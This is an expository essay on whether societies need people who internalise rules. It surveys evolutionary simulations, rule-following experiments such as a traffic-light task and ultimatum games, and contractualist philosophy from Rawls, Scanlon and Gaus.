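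In the models, people can also differ in how much they internalise norms. Gavrilets and Richerson most often found intermediate levels of internalisation. Under some conditions they also found a few "oversocialized" agents, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" ones, whom norms didn't affect at all. NIMBioS compares the first type with suicide bombers and the second with psychopaths, but the simulations contain no data about either. Kido and Takezawa's punishing societies split into "vigilantes", who had strongly internalised the norm of punishing, and everyone else, who calculated their own payoffs and cooperated to avoid punishment. Most members of a group cooperated if more than half of the group were punishers.

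This is close to the society Gaus describes once he concedes that only some people have to be rule-following punishers. But Kido and Takezawa supply the norm themselves and keep it the same for all 30,000 generations. They show how people could come to care about a norm of punishing free riders, and acknowledge that they don't explain where the norm came from.

### Doing what most people do

Kido and Takezawa then added a second kind of internalisation, in which agents prefer to do whatever most of their group does. This conformity didn't evolve if the agents began with almost none of it. But people may have become conformists for other reasons, since copying the majority is often a good way to learn things such as which plants are safe to eat. Conformity would then be an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another.

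When the agents started with a moderate tendency to conform, cooperation evolved under many more conditions. About 60% cooperated even when the norm placed no value on either cooperating or punishing. In many runs, what sustained cooperation later changed. In one, conformity had produced widespread cooperation by about the 300th generation. Cooperation then fell to roughly half but had recovered by about the 2,500th generation, when punishers maintained it and very little conformity was left.

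Conformity seems to have helped cooperation get started but done little to maintain it. When Kido and Takezawa had groups that conformity had made cooperative play another 40 rounds, cooperation was unstable because it depended on how many people happened to be cooperating. Conformity can also preserve cheating. When children copied their parents' behaviour instead of starting at random, cooperation could not emerge once cheating had become established.

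### A minority that changes what others do

Vigilantes can punish only the cheats they find out about. Odouard and colleagues therefore modelled a society in which half of all acts go unobserved. Each member of a group can give up something to produce a larger benefit for the group. Before deciding, she learns her chance of being observed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. People seen shirking get no share of the benefit, and the others lose nothing by withholding it.

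In simulations by Odouard and colleagues, internalisers gradually come to cooperate regardless of who is watching, as long as most of their group cooperates. If most of the group stops, they drift back towards calculating their own payoffs. Internalisers made up 2% of the population at the start and could die out. Comparison runs replaced them with people who always cooperated, who could also die out.

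One evolutionary model had two versions. In the first, 60 groups of 35 agents sometimes fought each other, and in the second, smaller groups competed for land on a grid. Internalisers remained a minority in both. They made no significant difference to cooperation when its benefit was low compared with its cost, because hardly anyone cooperated, or when the benefit was high, because many people cooperated anyway. When the benefit was roughly three to three and a half times the cost, societies that included internalisers cooperated more. In most of these cases, cooperation at least doubled, not counting what agents did by mistake. Internalisers had the largest effect when they were about 10% of the population, and most of the increase came from people who were not internalisers.

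The paper's title names three ways in which internalisers had this effect. They polarised groups, so that groups with many internalisers tended to cooperate either almost completely or hardly at all. If one group starts with 40% cooperators and another with 60%, internalisers widen the gap, which gives the more cooperative group a bigger advantage over its rival.

Internalisers also helped restart cooperation, and were often the first to cooperate again after a long or severe collapse. In the version with land, slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up 33% of the time spent in low cooperation in societies without internalisers, and 3% in societies with them. This effect was much weaker in the version with fighting.

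Finally, internalisers stabilised cooperation, so good periods lasted longer in societies that included them. Their own good periods were shorter than other people's, and in the version with land they cooperated no more than others on average.

A simplified calculation, which leaves out mistakes, learning and competition between groups, shows how a few committed people can change whether everyone else gains by cooperating. Suppose a member who cooperates gives up 1 unit and produces a benefit of 3.25. A calculating member cooperates only if her chance of being observed, multiplied by the share she would lose, is at least 1. If all the calculators currently cooperate when that chance is above one half, the share must be at least 2 for this to be worthwhile.

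| | Everyone calculates | One in ten always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Members who cooperate** | 50% | 55% |
| **Members seen shirking** | 12.5% | 11.25% |
| **Benefit per member of the group** | 1.63 | 1.79 |
| **Share for each member not seen shirking** | 1.86 | 2.01 |

If everyone calculates, the share is too small, so some people stop cooperating. This shrinks the share further, until nobody cooperates. If one in ten always cooperates, the share is just large enough for the calculators to keep cooperating about half the time. With a benefit of 4, the calculators could have sustained cooperation by themselves, because the share would have been 2.29. With a benefit of 2.75, even the committed tenth would have raised the share only to 1.70, which is too small. These three cases match the pattern that Odouard and colleagues found.

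In this example, the committed tenth can't start cooperation alone. If no calculator is cooperating, the share is about 0.59, and none of them would gain by starting. In the full model, chance differences between groups and changes in the internalisers' behaviour can start cooperation.

### Cooperation under a hierarchy

*Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) uses almost the same formula as Gavrilets and Richerson, but after each collective task, agents in a group fight in pairs. The higher-ranked agent wins nine times in ten, and the winner takes the loser's share of the group's earnings and rises in rank. Low-ranked agents expect to lose their earnings, so they give less weight to their material payoff.

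When rank had no upper or lower limit, early winners kept winning. About half of the population cooperated, nearly all of them low-ranked, and the rest lived off their work. Very little internalisation evolved, because the people who would have gained most from internalising the norm had so little left after the fights that they hardly ever had children.

When Lozano and colleagues limited how far apart ranks could be, people moved between ranks more often. Internalisation became significant and a large part of the population cooperated, but society still had an upper and a lower class. Internalisation may even have made this hierarchy easier to maintain, since a worker who values the work itself needs less of the product to keep working.

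### Choosing partners who care about the rule

In Gintis's model, useful norms and social pressure make up for what internalisers lose within their own group. In the other models, competition between groups does this. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* instead appeals to partner choice. Suppose hunters depend on one another to share meat and honey. A hunter who reasons instrumentally has good reason to prefer a partner who finds sharing rewarding in itself, because that partner will share even when he could hide the food. If enough hunters choose partners this way, internalising the rule benefits the individual. Displays of trustworthiness and the preference for trustworthy partners could then reinforce each other over generations.

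The proposal resembles Gauthier's argument that constrained maximisers do well if others can recognise them, and it has the same problem that cheats may pass as honest. People can't see each other's motives, so according to the paper, signals of them are reliable only if sending one means giving something up. How much depends on what a fake would gain. With the traders' payoffs, being accepted by an honest partner raises an honest person's payoff from 1 to 3 and a cheat's from 1 to 5. Sending the signal would therefore have to reduce an honest person's payoff by less than 2, and reduce the payoff of a cheat who meant to cheat only once by more than 4. Years of sharing food might meet this condition, because someone who enjoys sharing gives up less by her own standards than someone who resents every meal.

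This is a hypothesis about how internalisation evolved, and it rests on a verbal argument, with no simulation of how often people faking sincerity would succeed. It also leaves a continuing role for instrumental reasoners, who choose among potential partners. A village could contain many of them, provided that enough of their potential partners were sincere to make looking for one worthwhile.

### Whether cooperation collapses without internalisers

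| Model | Internalisation | Cooperation without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gintis** | More than 85% follow an altruistic norm | Impossible by assumption |
| **Kido and Takezawa, starting with little conformity** | Average weight of 0.2 to 0.4 where cooperation evolves | Rare |
| **Odouard and colleagues** | About 10% of people, where they matter most | Much lower at middling benefits, otherwise about the same |
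| **Lozano and colleagues, with unlimited rank** | Very little | About half cooperate, and others take much of what they produce |

Odouard and colleagues come closest to testing the question directly, because they simulated the same kind of society with and without internalisers. They measured how much cooperation a society achieves over a long history of rises and collapses. They didn't remove the internalisers from a society where cooperation was already established.

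The number of internalisers a society needs depends largely on what they have to do in the model. In Kido and Takezawa's model, punishing is a sacrifice that calculating agents won't make, so the society needs many vigilantes who will. In the model by Odouard and colleagues, the group excludes shirkers automatically, without any sacrifice by its members. Internalisers only have to make up for the acts that nobody sees, and a tenth of the population can be enough. If excluding shirkers required a sacrifice, that society would probably need more internalisers.

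Competition between groups matters just as much. Kido and Takezawa say that selection among individuals always works against internalising norms in their model, so their vigilantes would die out without group competition. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, dispute that group competition is needed, arguing that earlier models made punishment too burdensome by requiring punishers to punish every free rider in their group. In their simulations, punishers could evolve to punish only some of the time, and punishment could make free riders start contributing. Cooperation sustained by punishment then evolved easily because it benefited individuals.

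If Krasnow and colleagues are right, people could have evolved to punish free riders without losing anything on balance. A punisher might still feel indignant without knowing that her indignation benefits her. A motive that spread because it benefited those who had it can still be a sincere concern for the rule. Their simulations are therefore stronger evidence against the need for group competition than against the need for internalisation.

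What a society needs to develop cooperation also differs from what it needs to maintain it. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that once people reliably punish those who break a norm, following it is in each person's own interest. But someone still has to punish, and second-order free riders, who leave that to others, still have the advantage. The models therefore give more support to the claim that a society needs some committed punishers than to the claim that most people must internalise its rules.

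### Harmful norms

Internalisation can also sustain a norm that hurts the people who follow it. Gintis notes that people able to internalise norms can adopt ones that damage the whole group, as long as following them doesn't harm each person too much. Harmful norms disappeared from his simulations because groups that held better ones grew faster. A harmful norm could last much longer in a society with no close rivals.

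A norm may persist even if people don't believe in it. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) describes a model by Centola and colleagues in which people obey a norm they privately oppose, and punish others for breaking it, because they fear disapproval themselves. If these people become true believers, the norm can collapse, because believers in the model punish only when they see enough violations to make it necessary. When nearly everyone obeys, they stop punishing, and the remaining sceptics can begin to disobey.

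Experimental evidence suggests that punishment can support a bad practice. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, asked people to contribute to a project that lost money for the contributor and the group. Participants contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most people said not contributing was socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was available.

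People's convictions can also change during their lives, which the models with an inherited weight leave out. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) presents a model in which each person's view of what she ought to do moves towards what she has already done, what her peers do and what an authority promotes. Someone who first obeys out of fear may therefore come to think that she was right to obey. In the long run, average behaviour in the model depends mainly on the balance between material self-interest and what the authority promotes, which could be generosity or the persecution of a minority.

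## What experiments show about obeying rules at a cost

In evolutionary models, agents can care about rules because researchers build in that possibility. To find out whether real people do, an experimenter needs a rule that brings its followers nothing, carries no penalty for breaking it, and affects nobody else. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested such a rule and then added other reasons for following it, in a series of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans working online.

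### A red light with nobody watching

In the main task, a participant clicks to send a circle across a screen. The circle stops at a red traffic light, and a second click sends it on to the finish. The participant starts with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and loses one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. The experimenters told participants that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, that they could go through the light at any time, and that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green". According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, the typical bonus was $0.35 for people who waited and $0.85 for people who didn't.

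Seventy percent of participants waited at the traffic light, although someone who cared only about the money would have gone straight through. The figure fell to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them, so some of the original 70% may have waited without thinking about the money. In a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% obeyed.

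Gächter and colleagues interpret these results with a framework they call CRISP, in which conformity with a rule (C) depends on respect for the rule itself (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and preferences about what happens to other people (P). In the basic task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else is affected, so only respect for the rule and social expectations can explain why people obey it.

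People still have social expectations when they are alone, because they can think about what others do or would approve of. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked new participants whether they would follow the rule if 0–20% of others did, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 81–100%. They asked a separate group whether they would follow it if the same percentages of people disapproved of breaking it. Participants' pay depended on their answer for whichever of the five ranges matched the result of an earlier study, so they had a financial reason to say they would break the rule.

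| | Told how many others follow the rule | Told how many disapprove of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| **Always follow it** | 20% | 19% |
| **Never follow it** | 34% | 29% |
| **Follow it once the number is high enough** | 31% | 30% |
| **Show no steady pattern** | 15% | 22% |

Gächter and colleagues combined these answers with those from a later repetition and put the share who always comply at 22% or 23%. They treat this as a lower bound on respect for the rule. Someone who follows a rule only when others do may also care about it for its own sake, as Gaus's rule-following punishers do.

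Another set of experiments added the remaining motives one at a time. If a participant broke the rule, the Red Cross lost a $1 donation. In two further versions, the computer might also inspect her choice and, if she had broken the rule, take all her earnings from the task. The earnings below are averages estimated from typical bonuses.

| | Earnings from waiting | Earnings from breaking the rule | Share who waited |
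|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic task** | $0.35 | $0.85 | 55% |
| **Donation at stake** | $0.35 | $0.85 | 61% |
| **Donation, and a 10% chance of inspection** | $0.35 | $0.77 | 62% |
| **Donation, and a 90% chance of inspection** | $0.35 | $0.09 | 78% |

People who cared only about their own earnings would all break the rule in the first three versions and all wait in the last. The donation raised compliance by about 7 percentage points, the weak sanction by almost nothing and the strong one by 16. Compliance rose by 20 points as the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule went from the lowest fifth to the highest. It rose by 23 points with the same change in the share who followed the rule. These figures can't be added together to give a complete explanation, since some count people and others measure changes in an average. But with no donation or sanction, 55% of people still waited,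 which is about 70% of the compliance rate in the last version.

### What the obedient participants had internalised

Participants had read the rule only minutes earlier, so they can't have internalised it the way a child gradually internalises a rule against stealing. They seem to have already had a general readiness to follow stated rules. Gächter and colleagues cite a related experiment in which people put balls into a blue bucket because that was the rule, although a yellow one paid more. Each person's tendency to obey was stable when they repeated the task a month later. People who waited at the light were also more prone to shame.

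People who obey a rule at a cost in an experiment might simply be deferring to the experimenter. One referee of *Why people follow rules* asks whether online workers feared a bad rating, another suggests that some wanted to help science, and a third points out that participants might have expected the light to change sooner. Gächter and colleagues reply in the published paper that rules are by nature demands, so a wish to do what the experimenter asks is part of what they are studying. They also found that 60% of students obeyed in a university laboratory, where they had no online rating to protect.

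That answers the worry about ratings, but obeying a person in charge still differs from accepting a rule that members of a group hold one another to. The participants did see the rule as more than a private request. In a separate group of spectators, 90% said most people would judge breaking the rule to be socially inappropriate. Still, a society in which people obeyed whoever announced the rules would be at that person's mercy.

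Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tested how far people defer to rules. They drew on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a legal rule gives people a reason to stop weighing the considerations for and against an act. In their game, one player made a choice that affected another player's earnings. She did not know at first what the effect would be, but she could find out before choosing. Some participants received no rule, some received a rule requesting a beneficial choice, and some received a rule requesting a sacrificial one.

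Compliance was high whichever choice the rule called for. People with a rule were also less interested in finding out how their choice would affect the other player, even when finding out was free and the other player might be hurt. This fits Vanberg's claim that following a rule means not calculating the consequences each time. A readiness to follow rules can therefore support bad rules as well as good ones, as it did in some of the evolutionary models.

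In one repeat of the traffic light task, run in 2021, only 25% of participants obeyed, compared with the usual 55–70%. Gächter and colleagues think the data are unreliable, because 60% of participants had internet addresses suspected of hiding their location and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Among those new to the task, 32% obeyed, compared with 15% of the rest. People who disguise their location to take paid surveys may be unusually interested in the money, so the result is weak evidence about everyone else, but it does show that the rate of obedience depends on who takes part.

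### Seeing someone else break the rule

Many people who obey rules do so only if others obey too, so a few breaches could have a large effect. Gächter and colleagues had participants repeat the traffic light task while watching the recorded moves of up to six earlier participants. Among participants who saw no one else's moves, 77% obeyed on this second attempt. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about 8 percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55% still obeyed, and seeing everyone obey made no significant difference.

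Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, tested whether it matters who breaks the rule. Their 7,033 participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid $1 and the other $0.50, and the rule was to take the $0.50 branch. The task involves no waiting, so patience can't explain the results. Each participant first watched seven others choose. When all seven obeyed, 60.2% of participants obeyed, compared with 54.5% when one of the seven broke the rule.

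The experimenters had divided people into groups by whether they saw a photographed dress as blue and black or as white and gold. Even this trivial-sounding division led people in a pilot study to favour members of their own group when dividing money. Bicchieri and colleagues expected a breach by a member of the participant's own group to reduce compliance more than a breach by an outsider. Compliance fell by 8 points when all seven belonged to the participant's group and by 5.6 when none did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the same is true of moral rules, people can't protect a rule just by dismissing those who break it as outsiders. Bicchieri and colleagues caution that their rule had no moral content and that breaking it threatened nobody's group.

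In an earlier experiment by Bicchieri, Dimant, Gächter and colleagues (2022), people could give to a donation or take from it. They responded to both good and bad examples from people they felt close to, but only to bad examples from people they felt distant from. This is discouraging for large societies, where most of the people we see are strangers.

The answers people gave in the traffic light study allow a rough estimate of how far a rule would decline. About 36% said they would obey if hardly anyone else did, and 60% if nearly everyone did. Suppose compliance rises steadily between these two points, taking them as 10% and 90% of others obeying. If people expect a share *x* of others to obey, the share who obey is then about

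0.33 + 0.3*x*.

If everyone starts by obeying, 63% obey in the next round, then 52%, then 49%. The share who obey, *x*, settles where *x* = 0.33 + 0.3*x*, at about 47%, rather than falling to zero.

If the 23% who always obey are replaced with people who never do, the share who obey becomes 0.10 + 0.3*x*, and compliance settles at about 14%. Of the 33-point fall, 23 points come from the people replaced and 10 from people who used to obey because enough others did. In this example, unconditional followers therefore raise compliance through their effect on others as well as their own conduct, much like the internalisers in the simulations by Odouard and colleagues.

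The calculation assumes that people always know how many others obey and keep responding in the same way. One referee expected the influence of others to be much stronger over many rounds. But participants who did the task alone three times, after answering questions about the payoffs, didn't become less obedient. Their compliance rose from 50% to 63%, then fell to 59%.

### Contributing to a common project

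Jumping the light harms nobody, but a player who breaks the implicit rule of doing one's share in a public goods game leaves the other players worse off. In a common version, four players each have 20 tokens, and every token contributed to a project pays 0.4 to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32, and if nobody contributes, each gets 20. But a player who keeps her tokens while the other three contribute theirs gets 44, because each token she contributed would return only 0.4 to her. This makes it a mixed-motive game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

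Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked players how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might contribute. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave.

When people play such a game repeatedly, contributions typically start fairly high and then decline. This can happen even when most players are willing to cooperate. Suppose a group contains one free rider and three people who begin by giving all 20 of their tokens and then match the group's average from the round before. The average is 15 in the first round, 11.25 in the second, 8.4 in the third and about 1 by the tenth. The three cooperators are no more selfish than when they started, but they can respond to the free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators.

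Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players punish each other by giving up some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. Contributions were much higher than without punishment, and in groups that stayed together they rose close to the maximum. They were also higher when players changed groups every round, so that punishers would usually not benefit if the person they punished behaved better afterwards. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would not have punished anyone in those groups, and if everyone had reasoned that way, nobody would have feared punishment.

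People might punish only to stop a free rider getting ahead of them. Costa describes an experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that tests this. Three players took part in a single game in which each gained 8 by defecting, whatever the others did. In one version, a player could take 6 from someone else only by giving up 6 herself. If she and one other player had cooperated, she got 24 and the defector got 44. Punishing him would leave them with 18 and 38, the same gap. Even so, 59.6% of cooperators punished defectors. They behaved as Gaus's rule-following punishers would, though the experiment doesn't show whether they were upholding a rule or were simply angry.

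Punishment can also provoke retaliation. Gaus notes that experiments have found large differences between societies in whether people accept punishment or retaliate. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that anger motivates people to punish free riders, but also motivates those they punish to hit back. Punishment deterred people only where they also felt emotions such as guilt, which weakened their desire to retaliate. So punishment may fail to sustain cooperation if only the punishers have internalised the norm.

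### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. They play once, anonymously. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

According to Costa's summary of the research, the median offer is 40–50% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. They also care about what else the proposer could have done. In one experiment where the proposer had only two options, 44.4% of responders rejected an offer that left him 80% when he could have offered an equal split. When an equal split wasn't available, they rejected the same offer much less often, and in one version only 8.9% did. Responders were therefore judging the proposer's conduct as well as the outcome.

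Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, changed the game so that a responder who rejected an offer lost her own share while the proposer kept his. Responders reported more anger in this version but rejected offers least often. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject offers that violate their code of behaviour only when this affects the proposer's payoff. They think people do so to reciprocate and restore equality. But the cooperators in Falk's experiment punished even when they couldn't narrow the gap in payoffs, so a wish for equality can't be the whole explanation.

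Responders may not be defending a general rule either. Gaus cites a study by Simon Knight in which responders reacted more to what a proposer had offered them than to whether he was generally fair. Gaus accepts that an impartial sense of justice is probably not the critical factor in these rejections and gives more weight to emotions such as anger. Responders could still have internalised a rule, because people can resent a breach most when they are its victims. But the study suggests that victims will do much of the punishing and may do little about offences against strangers.

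### Taking money and being punished for it

The power-to-take game gives more direct evidence about how people respond to sanctions. In the version described in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*, both players first earn money by working. One player, the taker, then chooses what percentage of the other's earnings to claim. The other player, the responder, can destroy some or all of her own earnings before the taker collects.

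Suppose the responder has earned $10 and the taker claims 60%. She can keep $4 and let him take $6, or destroy everything, giving up her $4 to stop him getting his $6. If he had claimed 90%, stopping him getting $9 would cost her only $1. Greedier claims are therefore cheaper to punish, but a responder who wants only money will never destroy any while she can keep some.

Reuben and van Winden (2010), in *Fairness perceptions and prosocial emotions in the power to take*, studied what takers did after responders punished them. Those who had taken more than they thought fair felt more shame and guilt, particularly if punished, and then lowered their claims. Gaus reports that punished takers who hadn't thought their claims unfair did not take less the second time. This fits the idea that sanctions work partly through norms people already accept.

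The experimenters didn't assign people their views about fairness, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. A taker who thought his claim was reasonable might also have blamed the punishment on one bad-tempered responder and expected better luck next time. That may have been a poor prediction, but it wouldn't show that sanctions can never deter him. In the traffic light task, a 90% chance of losing everything did raise compliance, but a computer imposed that sanction and nobody could retaliate. Informal punishment by other people is usually less predictable, so its effect probably depends more on whether the offender agrees that he did wrong.

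Reuben and van Winden also found that people disagreed considerably about what was fair, and that takers who thought they had been fair had not necessarily taken less than other takers. When people disagree in this way, guilt only discourages them from breaking their own standards. It helps to sustain a shared rule only if they have come to agree on one, like the families in Gaus's Reconciliation Game.

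### Whether laboratory behaviour carries over to society

Costa argues in the journal *Public Reason* that Gaus draws too much from such experiments. The participants in the studies Gaus relied on were university students who usually couldn't talk to each other, didn't know whom they were playing against and never met the same person twice. In ordinary life, people know a good deal about those they deal with, and this can change how they act. In one ultimatum experiment, for example, responders who knew the proposer's sex were less likely to reject an offer from a woman than the same offer from a man.

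The objection is strong against predictions of how often people in a modern society will cooperate or punish, but weaker against the claim that people sometimes follow a rule for its own sake. Experimenters impose anonymity to remove the hope of a good reputation and the fear of revenge. If participants knew each other, they might make fair offers to protect future business, and it would be hard to tell whether they cared about fairness at all.

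Modern life also includes many dealings between strangers. Costa himself notes that Gaus's theory is about large societies where such dealings happen often, mainly in markets. A buyer on holiday who will never return to a shop is in much the same position as someone playing a one-off game, though she can see the shopkeeper's face.

Gächter and colleagues used online workers, with an average age of about 35, rather than students. Almost all were American, though, and the researchers say their results may not hold for other populations. Anthropologists have run the ultimatum game in small societies in Asia, Africa and South America and found much more variation than among students. In some societies people seldom rejected low offers, while in others they often rejected even offers of more than half. People in societies with more market trade behaved more like those in industrial countries.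 Costa accepts that this fits Gaus's focus on large market societies, but it counts against the idea that a single sense of fairness governs how people play everywhere.

Martin (2026), in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*, asks economists who emphasise moral sentiments why people buy low and sell high in market experiments. One answer is that no accepted rule forbids it. A trader who gets a good price hasn't broken a promise or taken more than her share of a common project. People can be scrupulous about rules and still pursue their own interests where the rules allow. But behaviour is then hard to predict without knowing which rule people think applies, and the same division of money might look like a gift in one experiment and a sale in another.

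People may also follow rules in the laboratory out of habit, without having internalised them. They spend their lives among neighbours and colleagues who reward honesty, and may stay honest in an experiment that does not reward it. In the traffic light task, most people still waited after answering questions about earnings that had them work out how much they would lose, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. But people might keep to a habit when it loses them fifty cents and drop it when they stand to lose more.

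### Whether rules would survive without such people

These experiments give good evidence that many people consider more than their narrow self-interest when deciding whether to obey a rule. The experiments don't settle whether a society needs such people, because most of them deliberately exclude repeated dealings and reputation, which might sustain the rules on their own. Someone who believes that self-interest sustains honest trade can accept that some people would be honest even when it didn't benefit them.

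To test whether a rule lasts only if people internalise it, an experimenter would have to change the mix of people and see whether the others kept to the rule. The closest experiment here is one by Shmuel Zamir (2001), which Costa presents as a challenge to Gaus. People played repeated rounds of the ultimatum game with randomly chosen partners, some of them computer programs. "Tough" programs made low offers and accepted them, while "fair" ones offered about half and rejected anything less. Even when only around 40% of the players were programs, the human players adapted within ten rounds. Among tough programs they offered less and accepted less, and among fair ones they settled near an equal split.

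Zamir concludes that people make fair offers because fair offers earn them more. This is plausible for proposers. If half of all responders reject an offer of 20 out of 100, a proposer who offers 20 earns 40 on average. If nearly everyone accepts 45, a proposer who offers 45 earns almost 55 on average. A completely selfish proposer should therefore offer close to half.

But a selfish proposer profits from fair offers only because some responders will sacrifice money to reject unfair ones. A responder who rejects 20 in a one-off game gives up 20 and gets no money in return. If every responder wanted only to make money, and proposers knew it, the most profitable offer would be the smallest one possible. In a repeated game with the same partner, a selfish responder could have reason to reject low offers, since a reputation for doing so would bring her better ones later.

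## What contractualist theories assume about their members

Zamir's proposers could make fair offers without caring about fairness, and Hume's knave steals even though he approves of the rule against theft. So a philosopher who defends a rule by appealing to an agreement has to show separately that the rule is justified and that people will follow it.

Contractarians such as Gauthier and Moehler try to explain why people keep moral rules, and to show that the rules are justified, without assuming that people already care about rules. Contractualists, in the narrower sense of the word, assume that people already want terms that others can accept. If a society consisted of narrow instrumental reasoners instead, a contractualist might lose the explanation, the justification, or both.

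### Rawls and the sense of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. Choosing well doesn't require much virtue, because even someone who reasons only about how to get what they want might turn out to be poor, and so has a selfish reason to choose principles that treat the poor decently.

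Someone who agrees to fair principles behind the veil of ignorance only because she might turn out to be poor loses that reason when the veil lifts and she finds that she is rich. Rawls therefore relies on a sense of justice, meaning a settled wish to act on fair principles, to keep a just society stable. In a later passage that Gaus quotes, Rawls limits the parties to people who will propose fair terms and willingly keep them, "given the assurance that others likewise will do so".

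The traders' payoffs show how much the assurance matters. Suppose a trader with a sense of justice values cheating a cooperator at *w* less than she otherwise would, so that it is worth 5 − *w* to her. She has no scruples about sending an empty box to someone who has sent her one. If she thinks her partner will send the goods with probability *p*, sending hers is worth 3*p* and cheating is worth (5 − *w*)*p* + 1 − *p*. She sends the goods when

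*p* > 1/(*w* − 1), provided that *w* is greater than 2.

| Weight she gives to the rule | Share of partners she must expect to be honest |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | No share is high enough |
| 2.25 | More than 80% |
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 6 | More than 20% |

Assurance has the opposite effect on a narrow instrumental reasoner, for whom *w* is zero. She gains 1 by cheating if she expects everyone else to cheat, and 2 if she expects everyone else to be honest. Learning that most people pay their taxes should therefore make Rawls's citizens more willing to pay and Kant's devils more tempted to cheat. The people in the traffic light experiments who obeyed only if enough others did resembled Rawls's citizens, although none of them could gain by exploiting another person's obedience.

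Without a sense of justice, people might also have reason to choose different principles. Suppose a village wants a fund for its sick. It could ask each household to declare its income privately and pay a tenth, or it could tax salt, which everybody has to buy. The salt tax would give each sick person 6 a month. The income scheme would give 10 if people declared their incomes honestly, but in a village of narrow instrumental reasoners it might give only 1. Somebody behind the veil, who may turn out to be sick, should choose the income scheme for the honest village and the salt tax for the other, so which rule is justified can depend on whether people will follow it.

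### Hardin's charge of magic

Hardin called the sense of justice in Rawls's theory "magical", and Rawls does seem to introduce it just where his theory depends on it. The criticism fits Hardin's wider complaint, which Gaus quotes, about political philosophy's "frequent irrelevance to actual and plausible conditions".

Gaus thinks philosophers worry too much about whether a just society would be stable. People strongly tend to conform to whatever rules are in force, so he treats moral stability as normal. But conformists will follow an unjust rule as readily as a just one, and conformity did little to maintain cooperation in Kido and Takezawa's simulations.

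A better reply is that many participants in the experiments obeyed a rule or punished a cheat at some loss to themselves, so there is nothing magical about assuming that such motives exist. But Rawls's theory requires citizens who want to act on the particular principles they would have chosen behind the veil, and who want it enough to accept a heavy tax bill. Participants' willingness to wait at a traffic light and lose fifty cents is weak evidence of that motive.

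Rawls's ideal of a "well-ordered" society is more demanding still, because everyone in it accepts the same conception of justice and knows that the others do. Gaus rejects it. People who settle on one rule in the Reconciliation Game still disagree about which rule is most just, and he thinks this disagreement is useful when circumstances change. His example is sexual morality. Nineteenth-century dissidents had already argued for greater freedom, so their societies could adjust quickly once contraception and antibiotics became available. Societies with a more uniform morality found adjusting harder. He grants that people who disagree can't fully trust one another's justice. Alf may keep to shares by need, but Betty knows he thinks equal shares would be fairer, and she may wonder how firmly he will hold to her rule in a bad year.

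### Scanlon and the wish to justify oneself

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon published *What We Owe to Each Other* in 1998. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes his test as one in which each person compares the burden a policy would place on her with the benefit to the person acting. The policy is permissible if nobody could "reasonably reject" it. Scanlon assumes that these people are committed to justifying their actions to one another.

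A trader who receives an empty box can reasonably reject a policy that allows such cheating whenever nobody could prove it, because she gets nothing so that the cheat can have a payoff of 5 instead of 3. The imagined people who assess the policy need Scanlon's motive, the desire to justify one's actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Otherwise, each would reject whatever didn't suit her. Real people need this motive, or something similar, to act on the verdict.

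Now suppose that all the real traders are narrow instrumental reasoners. The imagined victim can still reject the policy, so sending the empty box is still wrong by Scanlon's test. Any trader could work this out, much as an atheist can work out what a religion forbids, but Scanlon's account of right and wrong wouldn't influence anybody's conduct.

Widespread cheating would still affect what the traders owed one another. If nobody else sends the goods, a policy requiring one trader to send hers would leave her with nothing and a cheat with 5, so she could reasonably reject that policy too. The test would then require her, at most, to send the goods if her partner does.

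It is harder to say whether these traders have any reason to care about the verdict. A defender of Scanlon can say that they have a reason to justify themselves to others but fail to see it. A follower of Hobbes will answer that a consideration gives a person a reason only if it connects with something she wants. If the Hobbesian is right, a trader's cheating may still be wrong, but she can sensibly ask why she should care. The fact that she would cheat doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect her to.

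A person with Scanlon's motive has internalised a standard for judging rules, which is also not quite the same as internalising a particular rule. She might break a promise if she were sure that everyone affected would accept her reasons. She differs from someone who merely wants others to accept her excuses, because that person would be just as happy with a lie that nobody could detect.

### The people Gaus leaves out

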